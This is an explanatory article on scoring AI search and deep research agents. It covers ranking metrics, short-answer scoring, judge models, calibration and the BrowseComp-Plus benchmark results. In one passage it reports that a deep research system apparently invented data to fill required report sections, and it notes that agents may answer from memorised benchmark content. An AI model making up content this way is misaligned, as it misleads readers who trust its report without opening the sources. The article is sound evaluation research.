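# Scoring AI agents that search the web: ranking metrics, short answers and long reports

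## What is scored when an AI agent searches the web

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by sending queries to a search engine, reading some of the results, and searching again until it is ready to write. A deep research agent is a search agent that produces a long report with citations. Google released one in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025. People use these agents for questions whose answers are spread across many pages, and most readers of the result will never open those pages. Their main evidence for how far to trust the result comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

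The rules for scoring AI search agents predate the agents themselves. In the 1950s Cyril Cleverdon, a librarian at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, began to test library indexes with a fixed collection, a fixed set of queries and a list of the items relevant to each query. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which began in 1992, applied the same design to computer search. Researchers on question answering added rules for comparing a short answer with a correct one. Long reports with citations are newer, and researchers grade them in several competing ways.

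### The agent's loop

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can take three actions. A search action sends a query and returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a short extract. A fetch action takes one of those addresses and returns the text of the page. A stop action ends the run, and the agent writes its answer or report. Before each action, the model receives the question and everything that has happened so far. The retriever is the component that turns a query into a ranked list, and the harness is the software around the model (its tools, prompts, limits and memory). Changing either can change an agent's score even when the model stays the same.

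Agents open few pages. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) ran six models through the same harness on 830 hard questions. The median run made between 14 and 33 searches, depending on the model, and opened one to three pages. The models therefore mostly read extracts in result lists, which the harness cut at 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

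A run produces three things to score: the ranked lists returned by the retriever, a short answer, and a long report. Graders may check a report against a rubric, which is a list of specific criteria, or against "nuggets", which are single facts that a good answer should contain. They may also open the cited pages to check whether each one supports the sentence that cites it.

### Relevance judgments

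Scoring a ranked list requires relevance judgments, which are labels that record whether a document is relevant to a query and often how relevant it is, for instance on a scale from 0 to 3. Researchers call a file of these labels "qrels".

Test collections are usually too large for people to judge every document for every query. The TREC-8 collection, built in 1999, has about 525,000 documents and 50 queries, which makes some 26 million pairs. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021) explains that relevant documents are so rare that a random sample small enough to judge would be expected to contain none. TREC instead uses pooling, in which assessors read only the documents that at least one participating system ranked near the top. For TREC-8 they read the top 100 from each of 71 submissions, or 86,830 query-document pairs, about a third of one percent of the total. Scoring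 programs then count every unjudged document as irrelevant, on the assumption that a document is probably irrelevant if none of dozens of different systems ranked it near the top.

Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, tested that assumption. They pooled the results of five newer systems with 52 old submissions that the original pools had left out. TREC assessors read the 3,842 previously unjudged documents and found only 158 relevant. The ranking of all 134 systems barely changed, with a rank correlation above 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. This is good evidence for TREC-8, whose pools were deep and included 13 submissions in which people had worked on the searches by hand. It is weaker evidence about today's retrievers because the test's dense retriever, which compares queries and documents as vectors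 produced by a neural network, came 96th, twenty places behind BM25, a classic method that matches words in the query to words in the document.

Newer collections seem to leave more relevant passages unlabelled. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) used debating language models to fill in missing labels, and found that relevant but unlabelled passages made up an average of 17.1% of the top ten results across 25 retrieval systems. The more advanced systems had more of them. In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) ran four retrievers of rising quality on the same 858 conversational questions to measure how the problem grows as retrievers improve. A language model then read the result sets that contained no "gold" document, meaning one labelled as relevant. It found the answer in 28% of these sets for the weakest retriever and 72% for the strongest. For a question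 about why glucose meters do not react to other sugars, one retrieved document explained that the meter relies on an enzyme specific to glucose. The same passage appears word for word in the gold document, but the retrieved document counted as irrelevant because it was a different file.

### Recall, precision and nDCG

Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the retriever returned. Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant. Neither depends on order, and order matters a great deal when an agent reads from the top and soon stops. Normalized discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, therefore divides each document's grade by a number that grows with its position. With $rel_i$ as the grade of the document at position $i$, and $k$ as the depth at which scoring stops,

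$$\mathrm{DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \mathrm{nDCG@}k=\frac{\mathrm{DCG@}k}{\mathrm{IDCG@}k}$$

IDCG is the DCG of the best possible order of the known relevant documents, so a perfect list scores 1. Suppose a retriever returns five documents with grades 0, 3, 0, 1 and 2, and no other relevant documents exist.

| Position | Divisor | Grade | Credit | Grade in ideal order | Credit in ideal order |
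|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.585 | 3 | 1.893 | 2 | 1.262 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.322 | 1 | 0.431 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.585 | 2 | 0.774 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 3.097 | | 4.762 |

Recall is 1.0, since the list contains all three relevant documents. Precision is 3/5, or 0.6. The nDCG is 3.097/4.762, about 0.65. Swapping the top two documents raises nDCG to 0.88 without changing recall or precision. Adding five irrelevant documents at the bottom halves precision to 0.3 without changing nDCG. A common variant replaces the grade with $2^{rel_i}-1$ to favour highly relevant documents, and gives the original list a score of 0.64.

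A missing label can distort the score of the same list. If the top document had a grade of 0 only because no assessor read it, and it deserved a 3, the true nDCG would be 0.96.

A search agent produces many result lists in one run, and a document found on the tenth search is as available to the agent as one found on the first. Computing nDCG for each list does not account for this, so researchers also compute recall over the whole run, which is the share of relevant documents that appeared in at least one of the lists.

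### Short answers and lists

The simplest score for a short answer is exact match. A program removes punctuation, capital letters and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and gives 1 if the remaining text is identical to a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Word-level F1, which *SQuAD* (2016), a widely used reading-comprehension benchmark, reported alongside exact match, gives partial credit. Precision $P$ is here the share of the answer's words that also occur in the correct answer, recall $R$ is the share of the correct answer's words that occur in the given one, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

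$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the correct answer to a question is "7 March 1994", an agent that answers "7 March 1995" has two of three words right, so precision and recall are both 2/3 and F1 is 0.67, although the date is wrong. An agent that answers "March 7th, 1994" also gets 0.67, because "7th" does not match "7". An agent that writes "The treaty was signed on 7 March 1994" gets 0.60, which is lower than the score for the wrong date, because recall is perfect but only three of its seven counted words match.

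F1 makes more sense when the units are whole items in a list. If an agent returns 60 items, 40 of them correct, and 50 correct items exist, then precision is 40/60, recall is 40/50, and item-level F1 is 0.73. But F1 doesn't distinguish wrong items from missed ones. An agent that returns 50 items, 40 of them correct, when 60 correct items exist also scores 0.73, even though it misses 20 items and the first agent misses 10. That difference may be the only one that matters to someone compiling every drug recall in a given year.

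Before a program can count the correct items in an agent's list, it has to match them to items in the reference list. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, pair the items one to one to maximize total word overlap. A language model then marks each pair as correct or incorrect, and any unpaired item counts as wrong. They use pairs because a model that sees the whole list at once tends to accept it when most of the entries look plausible.

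### Why judge models replaced word matching

A judge model is a language model that grades another system's output. For a short answer, it receives the question, the correct answer and the candidate answer, and marks the candidate answer correct or incorrect.

Word matching gave way to judge models because language models write answers in their own words. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) had two people check each of 1,490 answers from 12 systems to 301 questions. InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment. Exact match rejected "Jicheng" as a former name of Beijing because the benchmark listed only "Peking", and it rejected full sentences that contained the right year. Word matching also ranked the systems poorly. The rank correlation with human judgment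 was 0.23 for exact match and 0.37 for word-level F1, compared with 0.75 when InstructGPT acted as the judge. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), the system that ranked last of five by word matching on one set of questions ranked third by human judgment.

Early judge models tended to accept wrong answers that were long and confident. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, people rejected 86 of InstructGPT's answers, 47 of which contained material that the checkers could not trace to any source. InstructGPT as judge accepted 30 of those 47, and GPT-4 accepted 9. Current judges are more consistent. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), three judge models from different companies graded 610,500 short answers, and any two of them agreed 91.8% of the time on average. Judges that agree can still be wrong, since models trained on similar text can share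 a mistake, but a judge model is still the better tool for scoring short factual answers when the correct answer is known. A long report has no single correct version, so a judge model's verdict on it depends much more on the instructions and criteria that people provide.

### Calibration error

Many benchmarks ask the agent to state how confident it is in its answer. Calibration error measures the gap between that confidence and how often the agent is right. The usual version, expected calibration error, sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins $B_m$ by stated confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives it as

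$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions. On 50 of them it states 90% confidence but gets 30 right, or 60%, a gap of 30 points. On the other 50 it states 50% confidence and gets 20 right, or 40%, a gap of 10 points. Its calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 20 points. If it had stated 50% confidence on all 100 questions, with the same 50 right answers, its calibration error would have been zero, but a reader could not have used the stated confidence to decide which answers to double-check. A low calibration error is useful only if the stated confidence also differs between right and wrong answers.

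Search can make overconfidence worse. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model that answered from memory with the same model after training to use a search tool. On one question set, its accuracy rose from 15.5% to 43.1%, but its average confidence on questions it got wrong both times also rose, from 88% to 95%. With a tool that runs code, confidence on wrong answers fell. The paper's explanation is that retrieved text is noisy and tends to inflate certainty, whereas code gives definite feedback. The model had only three billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the strongest agents. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps. Stated confidence did not reliably predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number, and averaging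 over whole runs hid overconfidence that appeared late.

### The live web and the fixed corpus

Testing an agent on the live web reproduces the conditions its users face, but the test varies between runs. The benchmark in *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) sends its queries through a commercial search service with an undisclosed index and ranking method, so the extracts and their order vary and nobody can repeat a run exactly. Correct answers also change. In *LiveSearch* (2026), a finance benchmark that recomputes its answers by program, the correct answers to 70% of the questions changed over three consecutive days. A page that an agent cited may have changed, moved or disappeared by the time a grader opens it, as *LongSearchEval* (2026) warns. The web may also contain the benchmark's own answers, one of several forms of leakage that *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World*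 (2026) lists. A fixed corpus, a frozen collection of documents that agents search instead of the web, removes most of this variation, and people can label its relevant documents in advance, as Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) did in *BrowseComp-Plus*. But a fixed corpus is less realistic, because it is far smaller than the web, its builders chose much of it with the test questions in mind, and it contains nothing new. It also doesn't stop a model from using answers it memorised in training.

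### Four questions about trust

The question of whether an agent can be trusted is too broad to answer with any of these scores, but it can be split into four narrower ones: did the agent find the available information, did it use what it found, do its citations support its claims, and does it say what it did not find?

Recall over the whole run measures how much of the relevant material the agent found, and calculating it requires a collection whose relevant documents are known. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), where agents look for the papers that inspired a piece of research, about half of the right papers appeared in none of an agent's searches. Of the right papers that an agent did see, about two-thirds came from the opening search, which used the query as written, and follow-up searches added few. A correct final answer doesn't prove that the agent searched well, because it may have guessed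 from memory and searched only to confirm the guess. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests for this with questions about recent and obscure facts, which models answer with less than 2% accuracy without search. When models can search, they score much lower than on older questions and their ranking changes, which suggests that memory had contributed to their scores on the older questions.

To tell whether an agent used what it found, a scorer has to compare its search results with its answer. Liu and Zhu call a wrong answer a retrieval gap if the searches returned no document sufficient to derive the correct answer, and a utilization gap if they returned at least one. The two need different fixes, because better queries don't help an agent that has already found the page it needs. Yu and colleagues used a judge model to review agents' runs on 100 difficult browsing questions. According to the judge,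 MiroThinker-30B, an open model built for search, overlooked useful evidence in 12 runs. GPT-5-mini did so in only 2, but stopped too early in 20.

Evaluators have to check citation support sentence by sentence. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) samples sentences from the output of three open-source deep research systems, discards those that need no citation, and checks the rest for faithfulness and citation mistakes. These checks don't measure completeness, because a report can cite every sentence correctly and still leave out the most important source.

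An agent that says what it did not find is the hardest of the four to reward, because plain accuracy gives an honest "I could not find this" the same zero as a confident error. Reports give agents another reason to invent content, since a requested section or table must contain something. Yu and colleagues examined 100 reports from each of two deep research systems, again using a judge model, and found claims that the retrieved evidence did not support in 25 reports from one and 80 from the other. They attribute the higher figure to that system making up data to fill the required structure.

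Missing labels also cause problems when agents get credit for admitting failure. A convenient rule counts a refusal as correct whenever the agent retrieved no gold document. Kochergin and Konovalov checked this rule against what the retrieved documents contained. With the weakest retriever, 68% of the result sets without a gold document did lack the answer, excluding sets that contained part of it. With the strongest, only 10% did, so under that rule an agent would mostly earn credit for refusing questions it could have answered. A separate model that audited a sample without seeing the labels found a smaller fall, from 70% to 21%. Kochergin and Konovalov recommend scoring each refusal against the content of the retrieved documents.

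## BrowseComp-Plus: ranking, answers and citations on a fixed corpus

BrowseComp-Plus consists of 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. Chen and colleagues, most of them at the University of Waterloo, released it in August 2025 and published a revised paper in July 2026. People have labelled the documents that support each answer, so a scorer can grade the retriever, the agent's answer and its citations from a single run.

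### Building the corpus

The questions come from BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,266 questions with short answers but no sources. A typical question combines several vague clues. In one, the task is to find the title of a publication that came out before June 2023, mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations, and has three authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another of whom holds a PhD. The answer is a work on bread making.

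Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked for web pages that supported each clue. o3 produced nothing usable for 124 questions. The team dropped another 137 because they could not download every cited page, in some cases because o3 had invented the address. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours on the remaining 1,005. They marked the passage that justified each clue and judged whether the pages together were enough to answer the whole question. If they weren't, the student searched for better ones for at least 20 minutes before giving up. In a check of ten examples from each student, agreement was above 80%.

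The 830 remaining questions have an average of 6.1 evidence documents each, meaning documents that support at least one clue. The students also marked a stricter set of "gold" documents, an average of 2.9 per question, which contain the final answer. In the bread example, the publication is gold, while the staff page that places one author in West Bengal is only evidence. A gold document need not contain the answer word for word. If a question asks how many papers someone has published and the answer is 7, that person's publication list is gold even if the numeral 7 isn't on it.

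The rest of the corpus consists of distractors. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and the team downloaded up to 100 Google results for each query. These pages share topics and words with the question, which makes them harder to reject than random pages. But the students checked only the proposed evidence and did no pooling, so a distractor that supports a clue still counts as irrelevant. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that relevant documents may lack labels, and that using o3 to help choose pages may favour the kind of page that o3 finds easily.

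### What the benchmark measures

Chen and colleagues score a retriever on its own by submitting the complete question as one query. They compute nDCG over the top 10 results and recall over the top 5, 100 and 1,000, separately for the evidence documents and the gold documents.

To score an agent, they give it a search tool that returns five documents per query, each cut to its first 512 tokens. The documents average more than 5,000 words, so the agent sees only their openings, and in the main tests it has no tool for reading further. For 86.5% of the questions, the answer still appears in the opening of at least one gold document. The scores for an agent are:

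- **Accuracy**, with GPT-4.1 as the judge model.
- **Recall** of the evidence documents over the whole run.
- **Search calls**, the average number of searches per question.
- **Calibration error**.
- **Citation precision and citation recall.** Precision is the share of cited documents that are evidence for the question, and recall is the share of the evidence documents that the answer cites.

The citation scores are a weaker check than citation support because they compare lists of documents. An agent could attach the right documents to the wrong sentences and still get a perfect score.

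### The 2025 results

The first results, from August 2025, showed a very large gap between retrievers. These are the scores for finding evidence documents with the whole question as the query, with nDCG multiplied by 100:

| Retriever | nDCG@10 | Recall@5 | Recall@100 | Recall@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.6 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| ReasonIR-8B (dense) | 16.8 | 12.2% | 43.6% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (dense) | 20.3 | 14.5% | 47.7% | 76.7% |

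The best of the three put only about one in seven evidence documents in its top five. The agents did much better than you would expect from these numbers, because they broke each question into many shorter queries. In the next table, "dense" means Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

| Model | Retriever | Accuracy | Recall | Search calls | Calibration error | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | none | 26.2% | – | – | 24.6% | – |
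| GPT-5 | BM25 | 55.9% | 61.7% | 23.2 | 13.5% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5 | dense | 70.1% | 79.0% | 21.7 | 9.1% | 83.4% |
| o3 | BM25 | 49.3% | 56.6% | 25.9 | 12.6% | 86.7% |
| o3 | dense | 63.5% | 73.2% | 24.0 | 16.8% | 91.8% |
| Opus 4 | BM25 | 15.5% | 23.0% | 11.2 | 22.0% | 35.1% |
| Opus 4 | dense | 36.1% | 50.8% | 10.2 | 12.8% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | none | 3.9% | – | – | 73.8% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | BM25 | 14.6% | 16.4% | 10.4 | 69.0% | 37.0% |
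| GPT-4.1 | dense | 35.4% | 36.9% | 8.7 | 54.7% | 58.5% |

BM25 scored close to zero when given the whole question as its query, but GPT-5 using BM25 found 61.7% of the evidence over about 23 searches. The retriever-only score therefore measures a task that agents don't perform, and whether a better ranking score leads to better answers has to be tested separately. On this benchmark, the better retriever did help every agent. It also reduced the number of searches and cut the cost of running GPT-5 on the whole benchmark from about $400 to $361.

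The rows without a retriever show how much a model can answer from memory. GPT-5 got 26.2% right and o3 19.5%, while every other model stayed below 8%. Chen and colleagues suspect these two models may have seen BrowseComp in training. Either way, GPT-5's 70.1% includes many questions it could have answered without retrieving anything.

o3 has the highest citation precision, but it cited nothing at all in 22% of its answers with the dense retriever, and the 2025 averages appear to leave those answers out. Citation recall shows how much this matters. Chen and colleagues first gave o3 a citation recall of 56.2%. Their 2026 paper gives 43.8%, which is what results if answers without citations count as zero. GPT-5, which almost always cites something, drops only from 62.3% to 61.1%.

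A model can answer more questions correctly than another but cite less of the evidence. With the dense retriever, Opus 4 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B found about the same share of the evidence, 50.8% and 52.6%. gpt-oss-120B answered more questions correctly (42.9% against 36.1%), but Opus 4 cited more of the evidence (36.7% against 29.3%), so Opus 4 might be more useful to a reader who wants to check an answer.

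### Supplying all the evidence

To find out how much of the difficulty lies in searching, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the labelled evidence for each question and had it answer without a search tool. Its accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 35.4% when it had to search with the dense retriever. Annotators checked the questions it still got wrong with the evidence and confirmed that the documents contained the information needed. The 93.5% therefore reflects GPT-4.1's own limit, and a model that reads the documents better could exceed it.

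This is good evidence that the labels are sound and that the questions can be answered from the corpus. It is weaker evidence about what a perfect retriever would achieve, because the test also removed distractors and gave GPT-4.1 whole documents instead of their first 512 tokens. Chen and colleagues found that letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents during an ordinary search was enough to raise its accuracy from 35.4% to 43.6%, although it opened fewer than two per question. In a separate test, they had a second model reorder the top 20 results before GPT-4.1 saw the first five, and accuracy rose to 47.1%.

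Qwen3-32B, a small open model, answered 83.3% of questions correctly when given the evidence, nearly as well as GPT-4.1, but only 10.4% when it had to find the evidence itself. Its weakness was in searching. It averaged fewer than one search per question, even though the prompt instructed it to use the search tool.

### A corpus nearly a hundred times larger

To test whether the results depend on corpus size, Chen and colleagues added documents from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, for a total of 9,771,311.

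| Measure | Original corpus | Enlarged corpus |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@10, BM25 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| nDCG@10, dense | 20.3 | 16.4 |
| Accuracy, Qwen3-32B with BM25 | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| Accuracy, Qwen3-32B with dense | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| Accuracy, Search-R1 with BM25 | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Accuracy, Search-R1 with dense | 10.4% | 8.3% |

The dense retriever's nDCG could only fall or stay the same. The retriever scores each document separately against the query, so the original documents kept their order, and any new document that entered the top ten pushed original ones down. Nobody had judged the new documents, so they all counted as irrelevant. Some may have been useful, in which case the drop overstates how much the search results worsened.

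BM25 behaves differently because it gives more weight to rare words and estimates rarity from the corpus. Chen and colleagues think the larger corpus improved these estimates, which would explain why BM25's ranking improved even though there were more documents to search.

Accuracy doesn't depend on relevance labels, so it can show whether the new documents helped. With the dense retriever, both agents got worse, which suggests that the new documents mostly hindered them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the larger corpus does not change the findings about which retrievers and agents are better. The two retrievers did keep their order, but the gap between them shrank, falling for Qwen3-32B from 6.9 points to 1.7 (about 14 questions). Both agents were also weak and made fewer than two searches per question in the original runs, so the test is little evidence of how a strong agent would cope.

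GPT-5 scored 70.1% on the fixed corpus with the dense retriever and 59.9% on the same questions when it searched the live web through Google. The two setups differ in retriever as well as corpus size, but an agent's score on BrowseComp-Plus is probably higher than it would be on the open web.

### Changing the judge

Accuracy on short answers also depends on who marks them. Tevatron's *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard*, the official results page, now uses a different judge from the original paper, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Search Index*, identify as the open model Qwen3-32B. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, regraded four of the 2025 runs with a third judge, GPT-5.3-Codex. The answers are the same in every column:

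| Run | GPT-4.1 as judge | Leaderboard judge | GPT-5.3-Codex as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, BM25 | 55.9% | 57.6% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5, dense | 70.1% | 71.7% | 73.0% |
| o3, BM25 | 49.3% | 50.5% | 50.8% |
| o3, dense | 63.5% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

Switching from the first judge to the third raised scores by two to three points in most cases. All three judges ranked the runs in the same order, so the choice of judge matters little when agents' scores are far apart. But it could account for a new paper's two-point lead over an old score from a stricter judge.

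Calibration error was less stable. Hsu and colleagues and the original paper both report 13.5% for GPT-5 with BM25, but for o3 with BM25 the figure rose from 12.6% in the original paper to 39.1% after regrading. Different verdicts are unlikely to be the reason, since accuracy changed by only 1.5 points. The two teams may have differed in how they treated answers without a stated confidence, which the original judge was prompted to record as 100% confident.

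### Pi-Serini and tuned BM25

The 2025 results made BM25 look like a poor choice for search agents. Hsu and colleagues suspected that BM25 had been set up badly. Their agent, Pi-Serini (May 2026), uses BM25 with different settings, along with much longer result lists and more tools.

BM25 adds up a score for every query word $t$ that occurs in a document $d$:

$$\mathrm{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\mathrm{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f}{f+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{\ell}{\bar{\ell}}\right)}$$

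Here $\mathrm{IDF}(t)$ is larger for rarer words, $f$ is how many times the word occurs in the document, $\ell$ is the document's length, and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average document length in the corpus. The setting $k_1$ controls how quickly repeated mentions stop adding to the score, and $b$ controls how much the formula penalises long documents.

The software's usual defaults, $k_1=0.9$ and $b=0.4$, suit short passages. With them, ten mentions of a word in a document of average length count only 1.7 times as much as one mention. With Pi-Serini's settings, $k_1=25$ and $b=1$, they count 7.4 times as much. A single mention in a document five times the average length counts 57% as much as one in a document of average length under the defaults, and 21% as much under Pi-Serini's settings. In a corpus of long web pages, Pi-Serini's settings favour documents that are about the query over documents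 that mention its words in passing.

On a subset of 100 questions, the new settings raised the accuracy of Pi-Serini with GPT-5.4 from 64% to 82%. The size of that gain is uncertain, partly because the subset was easier than the full set of 830 questions, on which the same configuration scored 73.3%. Hsu and colleagues also used 100 questions from the benchmark to help choose the settings, although choosing only two numbers leaves little room for overfitting.

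Pi-Serini has three tools. The search tool retrieves up to 1,000 documents, stores the list and shows the model the first five extracts. A second tool lets the model page further down a stored list, and a third opens a document and returns it in chunks. After 210 seconds, the software blocks the tools and prompts the model to answer. It ends the run at 300 seconds.

Pi-Serini reached 74.6% with GPT-5, for $95 over the whole benchmark, and 83.1% with GPT-5.5, for $292. Under the same judge, the 2025 runs of GPT-5 scored 58.3% with BM25 and 73.0% with the dense retriever. Pi-Serini's lead with GPT-5 over the dense retriever run is about 13 questions out of 830, which could be due to chance. The agents also differed in other ways, because the 2025 agents could neither open documents nor look past the fifth result. The comparison shows that BM25 can support a strong agent, but not that it is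 as good as a dense retriever, since Hsu and colleagues did not run a dense retriever inside Pi-Serini.

Lee and colleagues offer more evidence that BM25's setup contributed to its low scores. They kept the same model and BM25 and changed only the index. A language model that had not seen the test questions wrote additional descriptions of documents, and BM25 could match a query to any of these descriptions. With gpt-oss-120B, accuracy rose from 31.1% to 58.9%, above the 55.2% the same method achieved with the dense retriever.

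### Surfaced, previewed, opened and cited

An agent that retrieves 1,000 documents and looks at five has found them in only a limited sense. Hsu and colleagues therefore record four sets of documents for each run:

- **Surfaced:** the search tool returned the document somewhere in a list.
- **Previewed:** the model saw an extract from it.
- **Opened:** the model read at least part of the document itself.
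- **Cited:** the final answer cites it.

They compute recall for the first two sets separately and for the last two together. In the 2025 runs, the model received everything the search tool returned, so surfaced and previewed recall are the same. All accuracy figures below use GPT-5.3-Codex as the judge.

| Run | Search calls | Results per search | Surfaced recall | Previewed recall | Opened or cited | Accuracy |
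|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, BM25 (2025) | 23.2 | 5 | 61.7% | 61.7% | – | 58.3% |
| GPT-5, dense (2025) | 21.7 | 5 | 79.0% | 79.0% | – | 73.0% |
| GPT-5, Pi-Serini | 11.1 | up to 1,000 | 90.5% | 62.7% | 45.7% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.5, Pi-Serini | 13.5 | up to 1,000 | 94.7% | 73.6% | 58.9% | 83.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Pi-Serini | 31.8 | up to 1,000 | 94.1% | 58.2% | 40.9% | 54.8% |

Hsu and colleagues compare GPT-5.5's surfaced recall of 94.7% with the dense retriever's 79.0%, but the two figures measure different things. In 13.5 searches, Pi-Serini can surface up to 13,500 documents, or 13% of the corpus, while the 2025 agent saw about 109. High surfaced recall doesn't by itself show that a retriever is useful, since one that returned the whole corpus would score 100%.

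Their own test of list length supports the same point. With GPT-5.4 and five results per search, surfaced and previewed recall were both 70.5%. With 1,000 results, surfaced recall was 95.8%, but previewed recall did not exceed 74.7% at any list length. Nearly all of the additional evidence was in parts of the lists that the model never looked at. Claude Haiku 4.5 surfaced almost as much evidence as GPT-5.5, but its answer accuracy was 28 percentage points lower.

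Previewed recall is the fairer figure to compare with the 2025 results. By that measure, GPT-5 saw about as much evidence in Pi-Serini as with the old BM25 setup (62.7% against 61.7%), and less than with the dense retriever. It also needed only half as many searches. Since its accuracy rose by 16 points on roughly the same evidence, much of the gain probably came from being able to open documents.

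Hsu and colleagues also looked at why GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 69.8%. One question asks which school an artist mentioned in an interview in November 2019. One clue is that the artist grew up in a town of about 114,000 people whose name took its present spelling around 1316. GPT-5.5 first guessed Warrington and found nothing. It then went back to the spelling clue, identified the town as Crawley, and reached the right artist after one more false lead. Opus 4.7's first search returned a page about the musician Renato Paris. It then searched for his hometown, training and collaborators, although nothing connected him to the clues. Hsu and colleagues call this premature branch commitment. Recall can't distinguish it from a poor retriever, because in both cases the evidence is missing from the results.

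### Current best scores

The highest published score as of early December 2026 appears to be 94.9%, or 788 of the 830 questions. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reported it in November for GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as judge. The CORE harness searches passages of about 1,000 tokens with a dense retriever and reorders the best 300 with a second model. It shows the agent only the most relevant snippet from each of the top ten, and the agent can then ask for more of the surrounding text.

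CORE's evidence recall was 94.5%, close to Pi-Serini's 94.7%. But CORE shows the model a snippet from each retrieved document, so its figure is more comparable to previewed recall, which was 73.6% for Pi-Serini with GPT-5.5.

The harness greatly affects the score. Vuong and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in three harnesses with the same passage index and judge, and accuracy was 84.7%, 91.5% and 94.9%. GPT-5.4 had scored 73.3% in Pi-Serini, with BM25, a time limit and a different judge. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, reached 87.1% in CORE. A score on this benchmark therefore measures the model, retriever and harness together, and readers can learn little about the model from it unless the other two are reported.

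With only 42 questions left to get right, BrowseComp-Plus can no longer separate the best agents well. It is also unclear how much of GPT-5.4's score comes from memory, because Vuong and colleagues don't report its score without search. They report that score only for Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B, which got 4.6% without tools and 80.1% with CORE, so that model did have to search. GPT-5.4's high recall doesn't rule out memory, because the model may have searched only to confirm a guess.

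Some entries on the official leaderboard have high accuracy but low recall. In the results that Tevatron published up to February 2026, the highest accuracy is 80.0%, from GPT-5-mini in a system called openJiuwen, with a recall of only 54.5%. GPT-5 appears twice with the same commercial retriever. One run had an accuracy of 74.1% and a recall of 80.3%, while the other, submitted by a different team, had an accuracy of 78.4% and a recall of 48.9%. The second agent may have relied more on memory or on useful documents that were not labelled, or its software may have recorded fewer of the documents it retrieved. The leaderboard does not include enough detail to tell which, so the higher accuracy does not prove that the second agent searched better.

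Vuong and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on 57 of the questions over a separate collection of 553 million web documents. Accuracy was 68.4% and recall 20.4%. An agent can answer correctly despite low recall because this version has about 117 labelled documents per question, many of which repeat the same facts, and the agent needs to find each fact only once. The drop in accuracy is therefore a better indication of how much harder the search becomes at that scale, although 57 questions give only a rough estimate.

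## BRIGHT-Pro and UDCG: whether a better ranking score means a better answer

The nDCG formula is based on how people read search results. Its divisor grows with position because people start at the top of a list, pay less attention as they go down, and stop when they have enough. A language model takes in every result it receives at once. It can also search again, and *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) notes that an agent can read a hundred results or try dozens of new queries without losing patience, though doing so uses tokens. A score that predicts how useful a result list is to a person may therefore be poor at predicting the quality of an agent's answer.

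In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) used 500 questions to test the effect of position, placing one relevant passage among irrelevant ones and moving it down the list. nDCG fell at every step, but the accuracy of Qwen 7B, a small open model, was lowest when the passage was in the middle and recovered towards the end. Ranking still matters to an agent because the harness usually gives the model only the first few results, so the retriever's order determines which documents the model receives.

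### Questions with several aspects

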